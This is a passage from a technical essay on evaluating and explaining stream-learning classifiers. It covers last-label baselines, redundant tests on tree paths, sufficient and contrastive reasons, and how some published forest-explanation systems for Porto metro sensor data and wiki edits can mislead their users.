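which equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's errors to the baseline's. If the baseline is the majority class, the score is called Kappa M, and if it is the last label, Kappa Temporal. The compressor tree has a Kappa M of 1 − 30/70 = 0.57 and a Kappa Temporal of 1 − 30/10 = −2. A negative value doesn't make the tree useless, because the last-label rule misses the start of every fault, just when an engineer most needs the alarm. It does mean that 97.2% is poor evidence that the tree has learned much from the sensors.

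Baselines that ignore the input features can score well on well-known benchmarks. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) tested two such baselines on 11 real streams, one that repeats the last label and one that predicts the majority class. Repeating the last label was right 84.8% of the time on Electricity, where the task is to predict whether a price will be above or below its recent average, and 91.4% of the time on Covertype, where the task is to identify the type of forest on a patch of land. Predicting the majority class was right only about 57% of the time on each. On the Ozone stream, the majority class did better, at 92.3% against 90.2% for the last label, so an evaluator needs both baselines.

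In Gomes and colleagues' test on Covertype, the full adaptive random forest was less accurate than simply repeating the last label. Its accuracy was 92.32%, but its Kappa Temporal of −0.56 implies that repeating the last label was right about 95.1% of the time. This is higher than the 91.4% above, so it isn't safe to borrow a baseline from another study. On their credit-scoring data, the forest's 93.55% accuracy was only 0.23 points better than always predicting the more common outcome.

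The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Assis and colleagues compared ensembles of 100 trees with the last-label rule by F1, and the ensembles scored higher, with 86.60% against 76.41% on Covertype and 91.33% against 84.43% on Electricity. One likely reason is that some Covertype classes are very rare. If F1 is averaged over the classes, a rare class counts as much as a common one, and the last-label rule does worst on classes that appear only in short runs.

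Single trees fare no better against this baseline. On Covertype, Gower-Winter and Krempl found a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for the last-label rule and at most 0.57 for any tree. On Outdoor Objects, a stream with 40 classes, the figures were 0.88 and 0.80. They also tested a Hoeffding tree that is reset by a drift detector. When they updated it every 50 examples instead of after each one, its kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.45 on Electricity and from 0.63 to 0.19 on Outdoor Objects. Much of the tree's success apparently came from being updated with the latest labels. None of the tests in its diagram use those labels, so its paths would mislead a reader about why it was accurate.

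Late labels have a similar effect on forests. When Gomes and colleagues delayed every label by 1,000 examples, the forest's accuracy on Electricity fell from 88.54% to 75.36%. The last-label rule scored well above that, but it had an unfair advantage. The published scores imply the same baseline accuracy with and without the delay, so the rule was still repeating a label that the forest hadn't yet received. A fair baseline would repeat the last label that had arrived.

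### Full-size forests and newer models

Gower-Winter and Krempl favour single trees but write that ensembles such as the adaptive random forest outperform them in most settings where memory is not a constraint. The margin varies, and a forest can also do worse than simpler ensembles. On a stream without drift whose labels came from one randomly generated tree, Gomes and colleagues' forest reached 93.91%, while a plain ensemble whose trees could consider every feature reached 97.20%. The forest could consider only a few features at each split, which made the tree behind the labels harder to find.

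Keeping recent data may matter as much as the choice between a tree and a forest. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested adaptive forests alongside three ordinary random forests. One learned only from the first 100 examples of each stream. They retrained the other two every 50 examples, one on the latest 50 and the other on everything seen so far. They conclude that conventional methods trained on stored data often do better than methods that react to detected drift. Rebuilding a forest on a schedule also makes its past predictions easier to reproduce, as it does for a tree.

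If a forest is necessary, Streaming Random Patches is easier to describe than its close relative, the adaptive random forest. It gives each tree one random subset of the features that stays fixed, so a developer can state which trees cannot use the motor current. In an adaptive random forest, the subset changes from node to node, so the developer would have to search every tree to find this out.

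In *Adaptive Differentiable Trees for Transparent Learning on Data Streams*, Köbschall, Hartung and Kramer (2025) try to measure the trade-off by reporting performance per unit of complexity for a new version of their soft Hoeffding tree, in which only selected branches contribute to a prediction. The new version outperformed Hoeffding trees on 20 streams and was competitive with Hoeffding adaptive trees. Forests also now compete with less readable models. *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (2026) uses the adaptive random forest as a classical baseline for a method built on a foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables.

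### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Rudin argues that accuracy and readability do not generally conflict. When the features are already meaningful, as sensor readings are, simple and complicated models often perform about equally well. In one of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and criminal history predicted reoffending about as accurately as a proprietary score that may draw on more than a hundred factors. A readable model can even end up more accurate, because analysts who understand it notice and correct mistakes in the data.

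For many data sets, a very large number of different models have nearly the best possible accuracy. Rudin argues that such a large set probably includes a readable model, so a developer should look for one before settling for an opaque model.

Small, readable models tend to predict about as well as forests when the features are meaningful, but there are many exceptions. In the household income study by Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, the boosted trees accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the small tree, even though the features were survey answers with clear meanings. On a stream, even if a good readable model exists, finding it may take a long search through stored data, whereas a Hoeffding tree processes each example once and chooses one split at a time. When the concept drifts, the set of good models also changes, and the search has to start again.

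An experiment by Gower-Winter and Krempl gives Rudin's side some support. Their time neutralising tree can filter out outdated examples before another model trains on the rest. They tried this on a version of the Hyperplane stream, whose boundary moves constantly. The filter raised the kappa of an ordinary decision tree from 0.38 to 0.73 and that of a random forest from 0.39 to 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the adaptive random forest. Filtering therefore improved the tree's kappa by 0.35, and using a forest as well added only another 0.03. The result may not be typical, because it comes from one artificial stream of a type that the two researchers had also used to tune the filter.

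I find Rudin's position convincing as advice on where to start, but a developer can't use it to predict how large the gap will be on a particular stream.

### Do fewer splits make a tree easier to read?

Haug and colleagues themselves warn against relying too heavily on counts of splits or parameters. Experiments in which people read trees suggest that a tree's total size matters less than the part the reader needs.

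Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The tasks included classifying examples, explaining predictions and checking statements. The researchers recorded the participants' speed and accuracy and how hard they found each question. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches per test and the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question, and found that this depth had the greatest influence.

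Trees of the same depth can differ widely in size. A balanced tree with 128 leaves has seven tests on every path, and a lopsided tree with only eight leaves can have seven on its longest path. The two may be equally hard for an engineer who wants to understand one alarm, but the larger tree is far harder for an auditor who has to check the whole model. None of the trees in the experiment had more than 11 leaves, so we can't tell from it how people cope with the hundreds of splits in the 2022 benchmark.

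Length is only one source of difficulty in an explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports six experiments, each with 100 recruits, that separately varied an explanation's size, the number of new concepts in it and how often it repeated a variable. In the two experiments on size, 88 and 73 recruits met the inclusion criteria, which screened out people who couldn't do the task reasonably well, so the results probably overstate how well an average user would do.

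It also matters whether people can see the tree while they use it. In a user study in *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people applied patterns from a decision tree accurately while they could see them, but much less accurately from memory. An operator who sees the relevant path next to each alarm can manage with a larger tree than an operator who has to remember the rules.

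*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites five to nine conditions as a rough limit on length. In the same work, trees up to 20 levels deep were less accurate than trees limited to four, so a strict limit doesn't always reduce accuracy. Testing the intended readers is more reliable than relying on such a limit. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes training people to use trees to spot suspected cancer cases, then building a model that predicts how well users will understand a given tree. In a second set of experiments, on Crohn's disease, using the model to choose trees improved both understanding and classification.

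### A decision rule

The first step is to measure the performance gap between the best readable tree and a full-size forest on the stream where the model will be used. The developer runs both models and the two baselines on the same examples, with the label delays that will occur in practice. The comparison should count the errors that matter, such as missed faults and false alarms, since overall accuracy can hide them.

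The forest's lead may come from one unusual month, so a single average isn't enough. The developer can compare the models week by week. Another check is the procedure used by Gomes and colleagues, who trained ten copies of each model in parallel and used each example to test one randomly chosen copy and train the other nine.

A reasonable starting limit for the tree's size is seven tests on each path that readers will see. If someone has to check the whole model, Piltaver and colleagues' evidence only covers trees with up to about a dozen leaves. A tree that exceeds the relevant limit, or whose intended readers can't answer questions about it, has lost most of its advantage over a forest.

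| Result of the comparison | Choice |
|---|---|
| Neither model improves on the baselines for the errors that matter | Neither; improve the features or the labels first |
| The tree is readable and the forest's lead is small or comes and goes | The tree |
| The tree is readable but the forest's lead is steady | The forest only if the avoided errors are worth more than the lost readability |
| The tree is too large for its readers | A smaller tree if it is accurate enough, otherwise the more accurate model |

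In the third row, the choice depends on the stakes. Suppose the tree misses 15 compressor faults a year and the forest 12, with equally many false alarms. If a missed fault costs €2,000, the forest saves €6,000 a year, minus the cost of explaining its alarms and of any repairs that go wrong because someone misunderstood an explanation. If a missed fault could injure someone, three fewer a year is a strong reason to use the forest. But high stakes also make it more important that an engineer can find a dangerous rule before the model goes into service, so the forest's lead should be large and well established, and its explanations need testing too. An operator who chooses the forest can keep the tree running beside it at little extra cost, and switch back if drift removes the forest's lead.

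## Reading one tree's prediction from its path

A developer who has chosen a single tree can show users the path behind each prediction. The path can be read as a rule ("if these conditions hold, the tree predicts a fault") only when the leaf predicts one fixed label. Even then, the path may not correctly list the conditions that mattered.

### From a path to a rule

A program turns a path into a rule by joining the path's tests with "and" and adding the leaf's label. The fault path of the compressor tree becomes "if the oil is above 80 °C and the pressure is below 7 bar, predict a fault". If a path tests the same reading several times, the program keeps only the range of values that passes every test.

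When every leaf predicts its majority class, the rule comes with a guarantee, which Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, write in this form:

for every input x, if x₁ ∈ S₁ and … and xₖ ∈ Sₖ, then κ(x) = c

Here κ(x) is the label the tree gives to x, c is the label at the end of the path, and each Sᵢ is the set of values the path allows for one feature. The guarantee holds for compressors that were not in the training data, at any motor current, because it follows from the structure of the tree.

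The rule guarantees only the tree's output, so it can still be wrong about a machine. It also works in only one direction. Oil at 80 °C or below guarantees the label "normal", but compressors with hotter oil and enough pressure get that label too. The rule holds only until the leaf splits or its majority class changes.

Izza and colleagues assume that each input fits exactly one path, but note that some published trees break this assumption. A few contain paths that no input could follow, and others have dead ends, where an input matches none of the branches. A stream tree with one branch for each compressor model could develop a dead end if a new model appeared in the data.

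### Leaves that use features outside the path

The counts that a leaf of a Hoeffding tree keeps for choosing its next split are also enough for naive Bayes, as Bifet, Holmes and colleagues explain in *Data Stream Mining* (2011), a guide to the methods in MOA. For an example with feature values x₁, …, xₚ, the leaf gives each class c the score

P(c) · P(x₁ | c) · … · P(xₚ | c)

and predicts the class with the highest one. All p features count, whether or not the path tests them.

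Suppose the compressors also have a vibration sensor, which the tree never tests. A leaf has seen 60 normal and 40 faulty examples, and vibration was high in 10% of the normal ones and 80% of the faulty ones. A majority-class leaf would label every new example "normal". A naive Bayes leaf, using only the vibration reading, would give a compressor with high vibration a score of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "normal" and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "fault". The probability of a fault is 0.32/0.38 = 0.84, so the leaf predicts a fault. The path does not explain this prediction, because it includes no test on vibration. Bifet and colleagues work through a similar case with three features, in which a leaf with 60% of its examples in one class predicts the other class with probability 0.77.

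The calculation is simple enough to show to a user. Before vibration is taken into account, the odds of a fault at the leaf are 40 to 60, or 0.67. High vibration is eight times as common among the faulty examples as among the others, which raises the odds to 5.3 and the probability to 0.84. A faithful explanation can list the path, the class counts at the leaf and the factor by which each feature multiplies the odds.

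Numerical readings make the leaf harder to interpret because it can approximate each class's readings with a bell curve and take its factors from the curves' heights, which creates thresholds that the diagram doesn't show. If oil temperatures at this leaf averaged 84 °C for normal compressors and 90 °C for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 3 °C in both groups, naive Bayes would switch from "normal" to "fault" at about 87.6 °C based on temperature alone.

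The probability can also be unreliable, because related features break the independence assumption. If a second vibration sensor always agreed with the first, the leaf would multiply the odds by eight twice and give a probability of 0.98, even though the second sensor added no information.

### Adaptive leaves and software defaults

Naive Bayes sometimes predicts worse than the majority class. Bifet and colleagues suspected that this was partly because new leaves base their estimates on few examples, but their attempts to give new leaves a better start did not solve the problem. They describe an adaptive leaf that counts each method's errors. Before the leaf learns from a labelled example, it checks whether each method would have predicted the label correctly. It uses naive Bayes only while naive Bayes has made fewer errors than the majority class.

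One example can therefore change how a leaf predicts without changing the diagram. If both methods have made 22 errors, the leaf uses the majority class and labels a compressor with high vibration "normal". If only naive Bayes is right about the next labelled example, the leaf switches to naive Bayes and labels a later, identical compressor "fault".

A shortage of memory can cause the opposite switch. MOA's trees save memory by deactivating their less promising leaves and discarding the feature counts there. Those leaves can then predict only the majority class, and if a tree no longer has enough memory for any active leaves, all its leaves predict this way.

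The documentation pages for MOA (*Classifiers*), CapyMOA, a Python toolkit built on MOA (*HoeffdingTree*), and scikit-multiflow (*skmultiflow.trees.HoeffdingTreeClassifier*) list the adaptive leaf as the default for Hoeffding trees. scikit-multiflow's Hoeffding adaptive tree has the same default, but Weka, a general machine-learning toolkit, uses majority-class leaves by default. scikit-multiflow can also print a tree as a set of rules, but with the default leaves, an instance that meets a rule's conditions may not get that rule's label.

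A developer who needs path rules to match the tree's predictions should use majority-class leaves (option "-l MC" in MOA) and accept some loss of accuracy. With adaptive leaves, every explanation should state whether the leaf used majority class or naive Bayes and, if it used naive Bayes, show the factors it multiplied.

Adding a condition can sometimes restore the guarantee. With high vibration, the odds of a fault at the example leaf are 5.3. If the least favourable combination of the other readings multiplied these odds by 0.3, they would still be 1.6, so every compressor that follows this path and has high vibration would get the label "fault". When bell curves model the readings, an extreme reading can push a factor close to zero, so the rule may also have to limit the range of the other readings.

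### Tests that the label did not need

When leaves predict the majority class, a path is a valid rule, but it may contain unnecessary conditions. For example, a tree for the function "A or B" might test A first, predict "true" if A is true, and test B only if A is false. For an example with A false and B true, the path is "A is false and B is true", although B being true is enough to guarantee the label. The condition on A is also misleading, because it suggests that A being false helped to produce the label, when the label would have been the same with A true.

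Testing B first would only move the problem to examples with A true and B false. Izza and colleagues prove that no order of tests avoids it, using the function "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ". Whichever feature the tree tests first, the label is settled if that feature is true. If it is false, the rest of the tree has to compute the same kind of function for the remaining m − 1 features. Repeating this argument leads to a path with m tests, on which m − 1 features are false and the last one is true. That last feature would have been enough. Even the smallest tree that computes the function correctly therefore has a path m times as long as necessary. (The proof assumes that the learner never tests a feature that has the same value in all the remaining examples.)

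A path can include tests that its prediction doesn't need, because the paths of a tree never overlap. An example that satisfies several short rules can follow only one path, and that path must include the tests that separate it from the other paths. Izza and colleagues show that a tree avoids needless tests only if no condition could be dropped from any of its paths, and argue that few functions allow such a tree.

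### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason explains why the tree gave an example its label. It is a set of features whose values in the example guarantee that label, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any one feature removes the guarantee.

A contrastive reason answers "why not another label?". It is a set of features that could change the label if they alone took different values, and from which no feature can be dropped. The compressor tree with majority-class leaves gives these reasons:

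| Compressor and label | Path | Minimal sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 °C, 6.2 bar: fault | above 80 °C, below 7 bar | temperature and pressure together | temperature; pressure |
| 86 °C, 8 bar: normal | above 80 °C, at least 7 bar | pressure | pressure |
| 75 °C, 6 bar: normal | 80 °C or below | temperature | temperature |
| 75 °C, 8 bar: normal | 80 °C or below | temperature; pressure | temperature and pressure together |

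In every row, each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with each contrastive reason. This is always true, because otherwise we could change the label without changing any of the features that guarantee it. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that include at least one feature from every contrastive reason and would stop doing so if any feature were removed. A program that has found all the reasons of one type can therefore work out all those of the other.

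The sufficient reason in the last row uses a feature that isn't on the path. The compressor at 75 °C and 8 bar never reaches the pressure test, but its pressure alone is enough to guarantee the label "normal". Izza and colleagues leave out such reasons because they want to explain the path. An engineer may still find this one useful because it implies that the label will stay "normal" if the oil heats up.

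Contrastive reasons name the features to change but not the new values. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that rejects a university applicant. One contrastive reason is the applicant's medium grade average and failed essay. If the applicant had passed the essay, the classifier would have admitted them with a high average but still rejected them with a low one. An explanation for users should therefore include values, such as "the label would have been 'normal' at 7 bar or more". With more than two classes, the explanation should also name the alternative label, because the changes that lead to one class may not lead to another.

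### A procedure for dropping needless tests

Izza and colleagues give a simple procedure for shortening a path:

1. Fix the features on the path to the ranges that the path allows, and leave all other features free.
2. Free one of the fixed features.
3. Search the tree from the root. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch. At a test on a fixed feature, follow only the branches that fit its range.
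4. If the search reaches a leaf with a different label, fix the feature again. If it does not, leave the feature free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features on the path.

The features still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient reason. For the compressor at 86 °C and 8 bar, the program first frees the temperature. The only fault leaf requires a pressure below 7 bar, so the search can't reach it and the temperature stays free. When the program also frees the pressure, the search reaches the fault leaf, so the pressure has to stay fixed. The resulting rule is "if the pressure is at least 7 bar, predict normal".

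One pass through the features is enough. Freeing more features can only open up more leaves to the search, so a feature that was needed earlier in the pass can't become unnecessary later. Each search visits a node at most once, so the work grows at most with the number of nodes times the number of features. For a tree with 127 tests and 128 leaves, shortening a path with seven features takes at most 7 × 255 = 1,785 visits. (For a forest the check is much harder, because the label depends on many trees at once.)

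The procedure removes whole features, so it can leave a range narrower than necessary. Izza and colleagues apply it to a published tree that predicts reoffending. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences, it drops juvenile crimes and keeps "two or three priors, age 25 or below". In that tree "two or more priors" would also have been enough, but Izza and colleagues leave such widening to future work. In a tree trained on a stream, one path often tests the same numerical feature several times, so a developer could also try dropping each inequality separately.

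The condition "whatever values the other features take" also covers combinations of values that can't occur. If the only route to a different label required a motor to be switched off but drawing a high current, the procedure would keep a feature just to block that route. Izza and colleagues describe a second version, based on logical formulas, that can account for constraints on which combinations are possible. It still runs in polynomial time if the constraints are simple if-then rules.

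### How common needless tests are

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy on 67 public data sets with two tree learners. They limited trees from Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees, to six levels. The other learner, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), built deeper trees, even with pruning.

| Average over the data sets | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one needless feature | 32.1% | 46.9% |
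| Share of possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Time to remove the redundancy from a whole tree | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

In some trees, more than 85% of the paths contained a redundant feature. The second row of the table counts all possible combinations of feature values, not the examples in the data. If most real examples follow a few common paths, users could see redundant paths much more or much less often than these figures suggest.

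Trees designed to be small also have redundant paths. In four trees from two learners that search for the best sparse tree, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees classifies finished games of noughts and crosses, and one of its paths tests five squares when two would be enough. Izza and colleagues also list 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, each with at least one redundant path.

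They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations, but this is too strong for shallow trees. About two thirds of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees contained no needless feature, and a path of six tests is easy to read even if one is unnecessary. The evidence is much stronger for deep trees. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid data had a length of 40, but five or six features were enough to guarantee its label. Part of that reduction may come from merging repeated tests, because ITI often tests the same feature several times on one path.

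None of the studies cited here measured redundancy on Hoeffding trees. Despite ITI's name, Izza and colleagues trained all their trees on fixed data sets. Their proofs apply to any tree that sends each input down one path to a leaf with a fixed label, so paths in Hoeffding trees with majority-class leaves can also be redundant. The rates of redundancy could be quite different, though.

There is reason to expect higher rates, because Hoeffding trees can grow large and they split a leaf to separate the classes better, even if both new leaves predict the same label. In the compressor tree, splitting the cool group further by motor current might produce one leaf with 1 faulty example in 700 and another with 9 in 250. Both would predict "normal", so the motor current test would affect the score but not the label. A developer can measure the rate on a particular stream by running the procedure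 on saved versions of the tree.

A sufficient reason also goes out of date more easily than a path. The rule from a path depends only on that path and its leaf, but a shortened rule also depends on the labels of other leaves. The middle leaf of the compressor tree has seen 60 normal and 15 faulty examples. If the next 46 examples there are all faulty, its label changes to "fault". The rule for cool oil still holds, but for a compressor at 75 °C and 8 bar, pressure alone is no longer a sufficient reason, because the label would now change if the oil heated up.

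### One prediction can have a huge number of reasons

The procedure finds one minimal sufficient reason, and freeing the features in a different order may produce another. The number of possible reasons can grow extremely fast.

To see why, imagine a balanced tree in which every node tests a different yes-or-no feature and the two leaves below each final test have different labels. Take an example for which, at every test before the last, both branches would lead to the same label. A minimal reason then either includes the root's feature and a reason for the branch the example took, or leaves that feature out and combines one reason from each branch. If each branch has s reasons, the whole tree has s + s². Trees with one, two, three and four tests per path therefore have 1, 2, 6 and 42 minimal reasons, and a tree with seven has more than ten trillion.

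In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove that this growth is exponential in the number of features, n, even for trees only log₂(n + 1) tests deep. They also trained trees without a depth limit on 90 data sets and explained up to 100 test examples per tree. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient reasons, and two of these could differ in many pixels. The table gives medians for three of the data sets.

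| Data set | Features in one sufficient reason | Features in every sufficient reason | Number of sufficient reasons | Number of contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 6 | 3 | 16 | 13 |
| Spam email | 15 | 9 | 15,712 | 50 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 19 | 8 | 14,849,376 | 62 |

The trees had hundreds of nodes or more, so a small stream tree should have far fewer reasons. Audemard and colleagues also treat every threshold test as a separate yes-or-no feature, so a reading that the tree compares with five thresholds counts as five features. This may inflate the numbers.

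Showing one reason out of thousands can hide that a feature was necessary for the decision. Darwiche and Ji describe a classifier that admits an applicant, Luna, to an academic programme. The decision has four minimal sufficient reasons, including "passed the entrance exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown" and "has good grades, has work experience and comes from a rich hometown". The rich hometown appears in all four, so the classifier would have rejected Luna if only the hometown had been different. A reader who saw only one reason might think that Luna's other merits could have made up for a different hometown.

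Audemard and colleagues prove that a program can find the features that appear in every sufficient reason, and those that appear in at least one, in polynomial time and without listing the reasons. They also calculate the share of reasons that contain each feature and display it as a heat map. That calculation can be slow in the worst case, but the median time was at most a second on 87 of the 90 data sets. The share doesn't measure how strongly a feature affects the score.

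One can also choose the shortest reason. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but the simple procedure usually finds one that is nearly as short. On 11 of the 12 data sets that Audemard and colleagues report in detail, its reasons had the same median length as the shortest possible ones.

Contrastive reasons are easier to list in full. Darwiche and Ji prove that a prediction can have no more of them than the tree has leaves with a different label. A "normal" prediction from the compressor tree can therefore have only one, and a "fault" prediction at most two. In Audemard and colleagues' three data sets above, the median contrastive reason contained only two or three features. A practical display for an alarm would show one sufficient reason, mark the features that appear in every sufficient reason, and then list the shortest changes that would have prevented the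 alarm.

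## Explaining a forest by the paths of its trees

In a forest, every prediction has one path per tree. Several published stream systems present these paths as the forest's own explanation, on the grounds that a forest consists of decision trees and decision trees are self-explanatory. An engineer can't read 50 paths for every alarm, so each system shows only some of the paths or only part of what they contain. None of the paths includes the vote that turns the trees' outputs into the forest's label.

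### The Porto metro system

Metro trains in Porto carry a unit that supplies them with compressed air. In *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance*, Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) published the operator's sensor readings from this unit. In *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams*, García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025) used the readings to predict failures and explain the predictions. The sensors recorded 16 signals once a second from January to June 2022. Some signals are measurements, such as oil temperature and motor current. Others switch on under a set condition, such as a pressure below 7 bar.

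The data contain three failures, each of a different kind. García-Méndez and colleagues kept only the 606,424 samples from the day before each failure to the day after it. They labelled the two hours before each failure as part of the failure, so that the model would learn to give a warning.

| Label | Length of the failure | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 372,718 |
| Oil leak in the compressor | 66 hours | 202,684 |
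| Air leak in the air dryer | 4 hours | 22,021 |
| Air leak in "clients" (equipment that uses the air) | 30 minutes | 9,001 |

For the 30-minute leak, the two hours of warning make up four fifths of the failure samples.

The program summarises each signal over four sliding windows, from 116 to 1,399 samples long. In each window it calculates the average, the standard deviation, three quartiles and a Fourier transform, which captures how the signal oscillates. Removing features that hardly vary leaves 336. García-Méndez and colleagues also tried using only 12 features, the averages and standard deviations of six signals. They evaluated the models test-then-train on one sample in 50, or about 12,100 samples.

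| Model | Accuracy, 12 features | Accuracy, 336 features | F1 averaged over the classes, 336 features | Running time, 336 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 92.19% | 76.15% | 62.62% | 15 s |
| Hoeffding tree | 77.80% | 71.46% | 73.18% | 15 s |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.80% | 95.89% | 90.90% | 21 s |
| Adaptive random forest, 50 trees | 97.53% | 99.62% | 98.90% | 210 s |

With 336 features, the forest made about 46 errors and the adaptive tree about 500. The forest was slower, but it processed 58 samples per second, enough to keep up with a sensor that produces one sample per second.

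The forest's 99.62% accuracy is weak evidence that it has learned what a failure looks like, because the labels rarely change. The stream contains three unbroken failures, so the label switches only six times. If the samples stayed in time order, a rule that repeats the last label would make about six errors, for an accuracy of 99.95%.

The single tree would have been easier to display, but its tests might not have meant much. García-Méndez and colleagues gave it a tie threshold of 0.5. They call this conservative, but a high tie threshold makes a tree split sooner. With four classes and δ = 10⁻⁷, the Hoeffding bound falls below 0.5 after about 129 examples, and from then on the tree can split even if the best candidate test has only a tiny lead.

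### From 50 paths to a template

The Porto program explains a prediction in five steps:

1. Start at the root of a tree.
2. If the example's value is at or below the node's threshold, go left and record nothing. If it is above the threshold, record the feature's name and go right.
3. Repeat step 2 until the example reaches a leaf.
4. Do this for the trees in the forest, count how often each name occurs and keep the five most frequent.
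5. Insert the names into a text template.

None of the steps checks how each tree voted. For sample 1,340, the text explanation lists five features, starting with two Fourier features of the pressure in the air tanks. It then names the windows, statistics and sensors that matter most to the whole model. It ends with a sentence of the form "given these sensors, the prediction is an air leak in the air dryer", with details such as an abnormal pattern in one pressure signal for more than 30 minutes.

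The word "given" makes this sentence read like a rule, but the program never tests whether those sensor patterns would guarantee the prediction. García-Méndez and colleagues publish two algorithms for the explanations. Both produce ranked names, and neither calculates the durations.

They compare their text with rules that an earlier system produced from the same data, and find the rules hard to understand. One rule reads "if B6_TP3 < 5635", followed by a predicted error score. It is hard to read, but it includes a threshold and a direction, which the new list of names does not.

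### Two systems for wiki edits

In *Interpretable Classification of Wiki-Review Streams*, García-Méndez, Leal and colleagues (2023) predict which edits to the travel guide Wikivoyage will be reverted, so that editors can learn why. They call their classification algorithms "self-explainable". Their forest of ten trees reached 89% accuracy on the last 90% of the stream. Each example summarises one editor's activity on one day, and 40,000 of the 43,357 "revert" examples were synthetic ones added to balance the classes.

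To explain a prediction, the program selects the shortest path that leads to the predicted class and fills a template with the tests on that path. One explanation gives three reasons for a revert: the editor's average score for damaging edits is above 0.19, a quality score is below 0.02 and the revision contains the word "wiki". Unlike the Porto text, this explanation keeps the thresholds, the directions and the combination of tests. But it comes from only one of the forest's ten trees and doesn't show whether they voted ten to none or six to four.

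Choosing the shortest path also favours the forest's younger trees, which have had less time to split, so the explanation will often come from a tree that has seen relatively little data. A more careful choice would be the tree that differs least, on average, from all the others. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared this method with 11 other ways to interpret a forest. In their classification simulations, it came closest to reproducing which variables the forest used. But they call such a tree a "highly compressed view" of the forest and warn that it may contain misleading splits on noise.

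*Identification and explanation of disinformation in wiki data streams* (De Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels wiki posts as disinformation or not and lets the user inspect more of the forest's trees. With training delayed until 100 samples had arrived, its adaptive random forest reached 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia data, compared with 72.8% for a single adaptive tree. The system removes the trees that disagree with the majority and prepares one explanation for each of the others. The user picks a tree, and a dashboard displays its path and the model's confidence in the prediction.

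GPT-3.5, a language model, then writes a summary from a prompt containing the post, the predicted class, the confidence and a list of features from the path. Because GPT-3.5 receives both the post and the predicted class, it can produce a convincing argument for that class that has nothing to do with the tree. The dashboard also highlights three features as the most relevant to the prediction, but the program takes these from the step that selects features by their variance, so they may include features that no tree tests.

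### A forest of three trees

A very small forest is enough to check these methods by hand. Suppose each tree tests one reading and the forest takes a simple majority:

- Tree A votes "fault" if the pressure is above 9 bar.
- Tree B votes "fault" if the oil is above 80 °C.
- Tree C votes "fault" if the motor current is above 6 A.

The forest predicts a fault when at least two readings are high. The table compares the names the Porto procedure would record with the minimal sufficient reasons for the forest's label.

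| High readings | Votes for "fault" | Label | Names recorded | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, temperature | 2 | fault | pressure, temperature | high pressure and high temperature |
| Current | 1 | normal | current | normal pressure and normal temperature |
| None | 0 | normal | none | any two normal readings |
| All three | 3 | fault | all three | any two high readings |

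When pressure and temperature are both high, the Porto list happens to be right. The wiki-edit method would show a single path, such as "pressure above 9 bar: fault". This is true of tree A, but if only the pressure were high, the forest would predict "normal" by two votes to one. The disinformation dashboard would show the paths of trees A and B separately, and a user who opened either one would get the same false impression that one high reading is enough for the forest to predict a fault.

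The Porto method fails when only the current is high. The forest predicts "normal" because the pressure and temperature are normal, but the example goes left at both of those tests, so the program records neither name. It records only the current, the one reading that counted against the label. An engineer reading the list would conclude that the current was a reason to call the compressor healthy.

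### What the count leaves out

In the three-tree forest, the misleading feature name came from a tree that was outvoted. Larger forests have the same problem. If 26 of 50 trees vote "fault" and 24 vote "normal", the Porto procedure adds up the features from both groups without marking which group they came from. It also ignores the trees' voting weights, so when a few accurate trees outvote a larger number of weaker ones, most of the feature names can come from the losing trees.

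The loss of direction causes errors even in a single tree. The compressor tree from the earlier sections predicts a fault when the oil is above 80 °C and the pressure is below 7 bar. At 86 °C and 6.2 bar it predicts a fault, but the procedure records only temperature. At 86 °C and 8 bar it predicts "normal", and the procedure records both temperature and pressure. The list therefore omits pressure when low pressure contributes to a fault prediction and includes it when adequate pressure prevents one.

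It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the sensor measured how far the pressure was below 10 bar, the same tree could make the same predictions, but low pressure would be a high value and would enter the list. The Porto data partly avoid this problem because two of the digital signals switch on when pressure is low, but none does so when motor current is low.

Without thresholds, "high temperature" could mean 81 °C or 110 °C, and the engineer can't tell how much cooler the oil would have to be to change a tree's vote.

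The list also loses interactions. It can't distinguish a forest in which hot oil matters only when the current is high from one in which some trees test the temperature and others test the current. Keeping whole paths would preserve the interactions within each tree, but not those created by the vote. In the three-tree forest, pressure and temperature never appear on the same path, yet the fault label needs both.

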